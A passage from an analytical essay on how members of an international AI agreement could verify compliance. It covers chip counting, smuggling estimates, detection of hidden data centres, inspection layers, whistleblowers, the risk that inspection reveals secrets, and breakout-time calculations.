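Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Researchers who know who owns a chip may still not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the others with more work, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

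Large numbers of chips can be smuggled even when a powerful government is trying to control exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Far fewer appear in public trade and procurement records. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the same price per chip, those shipments would have held about 440 chips.

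Inspectors can also look for the data centres. Modern AI data centres need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands around the building or on its roof, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power a site uses. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find undisguised sites that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Electricity records can narrow the search, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

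If a government tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret data centre with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### What happens if 3% of the chips are missing

Suppose that the members of a joint project have a million H100-class chips and that inspectors account for 97% of them. If a cheat had the other 30,000 and ran them at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 960 days:

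10^27 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 960

The figures in brackets are the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the seconds in a day. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient, the cheat could get the same result with a third of the FLOP, in about 320 days. To keep the time at 960 days, inspectors would have to reduce the number of missing chips to 10,000.

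| Training efficiency | Time with 30,000 missing chips | Missing share that would keep the time at 960 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's** | 960 days | 3% |
| **Three times today's** | 320 days | 1% |
| **Nine times today's** | 107 days | 0.3% |

Inspectors would have to be even more accurate as the number of chips grows. If the members' stock doubled to two million, 10,000 missing chips would be only 0.5% of it. Faster chips have a similar effect, since 30,000 Rubin chips at 16-bit precision could do the original run in 240 days. An inspectorate accurate enough when the members signed the agreement would therefore have to keep improving to give the same protection.

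*Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, relies on a more accurate count. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If all of today's 20.2 million chips were as fast as an H100, the diverted share would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The smaller number would take almost four years to perform 10^27 FLOP, and the larger about 100 days.

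The AI Futures Project expects such a programme to progress slowly, and its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would advance about six times more slowly (likely range 3.5 to 8). *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a contributor to the plan, says that inspectors could locate 98.5% of chips. It says a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

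The sixfold estimate gives a similar result if it also holds for much smaller projects. A project with 1.5% of the computing power would advance about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it, so it would need 13 years to do what the larger project could do in six months. At the lower end of the range, it would need only about five years. It could also go faster if it learned better methods from others, perhaps through a joint project.

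### Checking what declared chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer, once complete, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
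| **Security features in AI chips** | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that members may not trust |
| **Network taps** | Jointly vetted devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| **Physical sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers rerun some of the work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
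| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Accomplices may lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other members cannot easily check the evidence |

The first three layers would help inspectors do compute accounting. The owner of a data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a random sample. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors then add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

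The lower the limit on training, the more complete the accounts must be. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100-class chips and inspectors confirm 97% of their work over 100 days. The unexplained 3% comes to about 10^24 FLOP. That would hardly matter under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times larger. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals with strict limits on training, and under the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained work would be enough for a banned run.

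Inspectors could make some checks without seeing the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. The restriction might become less effective as training methods that need less communication improve.

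Scher and Thiergart designed their proposals for a state that has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars on a banned AI project, and potentially billions more on defeating the inspectors. They therefore want verification to make a violation far more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Even allied members of a joint project would face much the same temptation to cheat if a lead in AI could bring lasting power.

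A limit on training would still miss some gains in capability, because models that reason at length can become more capable by using more computing power to answer a question, without further training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore considers wider rules, which might require developers to get approval before deploying an AI system, even internally, and ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Inspectors would then have to monitor the daily use of models as well as occasional training runs.

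### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

Chip counts reveal little about AI research that needs few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research, a few of which are preventive measures and not verification in the usual sense. They fall into four groups:

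- eight for finding or deterring covert projects, including whistleblower schemes, interviews and international search warrants
- twelve for declared organisations, including resident auditors and AI systems that review code
- five for checking the use of declared chips
- three for stopping the spread of powerful models, algorithms and data

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective at finding covert projects. He suggests rewarding informants and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

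Whistleblowers could be especially useful against a project with many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that its owner could not be sure every technician would keep quiet. But a government can limit what its staff know, as the Soviet Union did in its biological weapons programme.

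Inspectors could also track key researchers. Scher estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If twenty of a joint project's best engineers went home and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would probably notice. Inspectors could ask where the engineers worked, but would find it harder to learn what they had taught their new employer. MIRI worries that researchers will move to countries outside an agreement, where a few experts could make a large difference. Such tracking has its own dangers, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression.

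Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff. The convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Members of a joint AI project might be just as reluctant to accuse a partner, so routine inspections that need no accusation may be more useful.

These methods will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Scher expects such a project to need only chips once AI can do the research itself, so inspectors will have fewer people to follow and there will be fewer who might reveal it. For this reason, he considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

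### Following the joint project's results

Model weights are the easiest of the joint project's results to guard because the files are so large. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes tolerating leaks that are too slow to carry a useful model. At 5,000 bits per second, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at eight bits per parameter, would take more than three years to leak.

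The same limit would do little to protect a training method. A 30,000-character description would take less than a minute to send at that speed, and an engineer could just remember the main idea. In the example of the missing chips, a stolen method that tripled efficiency would save a cheat 640 days.

Inspectors could look for stolen methods in the national programmes. Scher suggests checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods that the agreement restricts. Under a joint project, reviewers could compare that code with the project's own. They could also test national models for improvements that the known chips and methods do not explain. Neither check would be conclusive, because two laboratories can discover the same method independently and researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it.

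A national laboratory might also use distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. The laboratory would need access to the joint project's model but not to its weights. The AI Futures Project says researchers still need better ways to limit how much a laboratory can gain from distillation. It is also unsure how early governments could tell whether they can prevent the theft of weights.

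Members would be safer to assume that the joint project's methods will reach their national laboratories. They could then concentrate on guarding the weights and set limits on national chips that would still be low enough if every laboratory knew the latest methods.

### What is ready and what it would cost

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether governments can verify it. Governments could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher also considers it straightforward to use whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by several employees.

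Checking what the chips are doing requires more research. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their location securely were at least two years away. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case could be ready sooner, because engineers could add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install in large numbers.

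In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was still one to two years away. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for funding, pilot programmes and tests by teams that try to defeat the devices.

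The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the AI Futures Project's plan, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%. For a €10 billion data centre, that would be €10–100 million. The estimate does not include what a member might lose if inspectors learned its secrets.

### What inspection gives away

In 1946, inspections that would have reassured the United States could have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this kind of trade-off explains why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. To confirm that a training run stayed within a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly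 a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

A joint project has fewer secrets from its members, so they can inspect it at little risk. A national programme contains the work its owner chose not to share. A member with a defence exemption would probably keep inspectors out of its military AI work, as France did with its bomb programme. Inspectors would then have the least access to the programmes that other members worried about most.

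Several proposed techniques are meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying data. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a statement about a computation was true without revealing anything else about the computation. Daley would also let the inspected party check what information the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but have not shown that they could do the same for a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

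Sensors can also reveal more than their users intend. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that attackers can infer secrets such as encryption keys from a computer's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against such attacks. Inspectors would need some of the same measurements. Shah and Feldman, writing for Lawfare, worry about adversaries who rent servers near sensitive American ones. Inspectors would have closer access than that, because they would be inside the building.

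Better technology does not remove this conflict. Daley points out that an AI system that is good at spotting violations will also be good at extracting other secrets from the same data, including data inspectors collected years earlier. A government that fears this will release less information, which leaves its partners less certain that it is complying. They may then demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

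Governments have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they will accept. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and science alone could not settle how many inspections were enough. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Members of a joint AI project could try to reduce such disputes by testing inspection methods together before negotiating limits.

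### How much warning would let a member close its programme

A member could safely close its national programme if it would discover a breach early enough to rebuild. In rough terms, the condition is

*B* > *D* + *A* + *R*,

where *B* is the time a cheat needs for a breakout, *D* the time others take to detect it, *A* the time they take to agree on a response and *R* the time the member needs to rebuild.

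Suppose a cheat needs the 960 days from the earlier example. If detection takes 200 days, agreement 60 and rebuilding 500, the member has 200 days to spare. If training then becomes three times as efficient, the cheat needs only 320 days and the member is 440 days too late. The member would be safe again if detection took 60 days, agreement 30 and rebuilding 200. To rebuild that quickly, it would probably need chips and engineers ready.

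Researchers have published more about how many chips a state could hide than about how soon others would find them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model on a nuclear standard, a roughly 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. Whether AI inspectors could match that would depend partly on how long a cheating state needed to finish its work. If they made a round of checks every three months, with a 40% chance each time of finding a hidden site, they would complete ten rounds in 960 days and have a 0.6% chance of missing the site every time. In 320 days they would complete only three rounds, and the chance would be 22%. The real odds could be worse, because a site hidden well enough to escape one round is likely to escape the next.

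Inspectors also have to detect a breach while others can still act. Daley argues that if they discover a banned run only after the cheat has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". The problem is worst if a member steals the joint project's weights, because there is no training run to detect. Counting the world's chips more accurately would give little warning of such a theft, so security at the joint project's own data centres is especially important.

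Members could save time by agreeing on rules beforehand. MIRI's proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would allow inspections within 24 hours when members had credible concerns. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of AI chips. A joint project could adopt a similar notice period, but the period would not stop a member that cheated without announcing its departure. MIRI also expects that countries with their own chips may rejoin the race if they discover a breakout and doubt they can stop it.

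Rebuilding times are uncertain too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability. Until governments have better answers, they cannot say exactly how much warning they need. Early warning makes a national programme harder to justify, as the insurance model showed, but a cautious government might still want some protection. It could stop training frontier models but keep its chips running for commercial customers, so that it could resume training if a warning came.
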